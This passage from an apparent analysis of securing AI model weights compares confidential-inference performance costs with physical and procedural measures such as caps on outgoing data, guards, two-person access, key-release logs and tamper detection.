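The first row comes from Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, which advertises up to 98% of normal performance. The second comes from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, whose authors work at Confidential.ai. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference, so all three companies have a commercial interest in the technology. Tinfoil's figures are more believable because it was willing to publish poor results.

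The GPU calculates at almost full speed. The delay comes from moving data and commands to it. The GPU can't directly read the processor's protected memory, so each message must be encrypted and passed through a shared staging area. Verma and Drean found that sending one command to a B300 took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4, and a model may need hundreds or thousands of commands for each token. Adapted software records a long sequence of commands on the GPU and starts them all with a single instruction. It also lets the processor prepare the next token while waiting for the previous one.

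Loading a model takes longer too. The normal fast route to a B300 carried 55.7 gigabytes a second, while the fastest protected route carried 15. At those speeds, a 2-terabyte model would take about 133 seconds to load over a single link instead of 36. The delay matters little if the model then runs for days.

Protecting a model reduces throughput more during training. Verma and Drean measured a drop of 18–32% when they fine-tuned two open models. Developers can avoid part of this slowdown by training only at a few sites they control closely, but those sites then need other protection.

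Developers still have to test how much confidential computing slows their own models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a noticeable delay and a steady loss of throughput on a single H100, and advises operators to measure each model instead of assuming the same percentage slowdown for all of them.

If protecting the weights reduces each server's throughput by 3%, a service that needed 1,000 servers would need about 1,031. With a 30% reduction, it would need about 1,429. At the full price of Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, about $3.1 billion a month, each percentage point of lost throughput would waste $31 million a month. This expense is a strong reason to adapt the software first. It does little to justify leaving weights unprotected, because the tuned systems lose only a few per cent.

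### Measures that don't depend on the chip

A developer can also make it harder to get weights out of a building or to tamper with a server undetected. The table compares these measures with confidential inference.

| Measure | Attackers it stops or hinders | Attackers it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential inference | Remote administrators; intruders in the host's software | People who can break the TEE, usually with physical access | A few per cent of speed with adapted software; fewer suitable chips |
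| Cap on outgoing data | Remote intruders; malicious software | Anyone who can add a cable or carry out a drive | Less room for busy periods; separate equipment for loading models |
| Fewer sites | Thieves who depend on a weak site | Thieves at the remaining sites | Less capacity and weaker bargaining power |
| Guards and cameras | Visitors, cleaners and lone technicians | The host's managers, if they run the security | Staff and equipment; fewer willing hosts |
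| Two-person access | One bribed technician | Two people who cooperate | Extra staff; slower repairs |
| Logs that the developer controls | Insiders who rely on hiding their tracks | Thieves who finish before anyone reacts | Storage and people to read them |
| Tamper detection | People who open a server after installation | Suppliers who alter it beforehand | Special equipment; more time out of service |

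#### Caps on outgoing data

A 2-terabyte file would take about 185 days to leave through a connection limited to 1 megabit a second. Compressing the file sixteenfold would cut that to less than 12 days, and compressing it a hundredfold would cut it to less than two. The limit gives the developer time to notice the theft, but it doesn't make theft impossible.

Such a cap would leave plenty of room for ordinary answers. By one rough estimate, OpenAI produces a terabyte of text each day. If 10,000 servers shared that output, each would send an average of about 9 kilobits a second, less than a hundredth of the limit. Images and video would need more bandwidth.

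The limits on individual servers add up, however. A thief who controlled 1,000 servers could take a different part of the model from each and have all of it in 4.4 hours. The developer also needs a limit for the whole site, which can't be lower than the traffic customers create. At a terabyte a day, an average of 93 megabits a second, copying out the whole file would take only about two days. Checking the answers for hidden data helps because a limit restricts how much data goes out, whether it is stolen weights or normal text.

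Where the cap is enforced determines which intruders it can stop. Anthropic has suggested an extra limit on outgoing data at servers that hold readable weights. A limit in software would fail if an intruder took control of that software. A slow cable has no setting for an intruder to change and, as Gloria Z notes, can't carry more than its physical capacity. But the same cable would take 185 days to deliver the model, so the server would also need a fast connection that only carries data in. One-way optical links of this kind, known as data diodes, already protect some industrial and military networks.

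A host's technician could get around all of this by plugging in another cable, so a cap works best where someone watches the servers.

#### Guards, cameras and a second person

Gloria Z expects cameras and locked cages to deter a dishonest data-centre employee in ordinary circumstances, but not an operator that is itself the adversary. If the host employs the guards and receives the video, its managers can ignore what the guards and cameras detect. The developer would get stronger protection by hiring the guards for its own cage and recording the video somewhere the host can't edit it.

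A remote viewer also has to know that the camera shows the right machines. Most servers have a small light that technicians use to find them. The developer could switch on the light of a randomly chosen server and check that the light appears in the video. A host showing false video would then have to imitate the light immediately, each time.

Two-person access means nobody can open a server alone. If one technician in a hundred would take a bribe, two chosen at random would both do so only one time in 10,000. This calculation fails if the host's managers choose the pair, or if the two are friends. Requiring one of them to work for the developer solves much of this problem.

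The extra person isn't very expensive. At Colossus 1, six repairs a day at two hours each would occupy a second person for about 4,400 hours a year, or two to three full-time jobs. Finding cleared staff who can reach every site quickly is probably harder than paying them, especially if the developer uses a dozen hosts. Small hosts may also refuse to let a tenant's employees work in their data halls.

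#### Logs and tamper detection

The most useful log is the record of key releases. If a developer starts 500 servers and the log shows 501 releases, someone has to explain the extra one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend recording every use of the key. For very risky models, they also suggest keeping the key management system disconnected except when a server needs it. An attacker would then have far fewer chances to request a key, but a server that failed at night might have to wait for someone to connect the system.

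Logs deter insiders only if the insiders can't alter them. Each server can send its records to the developer as events happen, so the host could interrupt the flow but couldn't alter records the developer had already received. A gap would be a reason to investigate. But if a thief forged the attestation of a server that the developer expected to start, the number of key releases would still look right.

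Tamper detection is meant to reveal physical access to a server. A switch inside the case can send an alert when someone opens it, and an inspector can later check numbered seals for signs of opening. A technician normally has to turn a server off to reach its memory, so the developer can also treat each unplanned restart as a possible attack and withhold the key until someone has inspected the machine.

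That rule would take little capacity out of service. Suppose Colossus 1 has 27,500 servers, 50 of them restart unexpectedly each day, and each restarted server waits four hours for inspection. The site would lose 200 of its 660,000 daily server-hours, or 0.03%. If each restarted server also stopped seven others running the same copy of the model, the loss would be about 0.24%.

These checks start too late if a supplier altered the server before delivery. The developer would have to inspect new machines and replacement parts, and compare them with ones it trusts, before the machines received a key. A host that receives thousands of servers a week may be able to inspect only a sample. If an attacker had altered ten servers in a delivery of 1,000, inspecting 100 at random would find at least one about 65% of the time, provided the inspectors could recognise the alteration.
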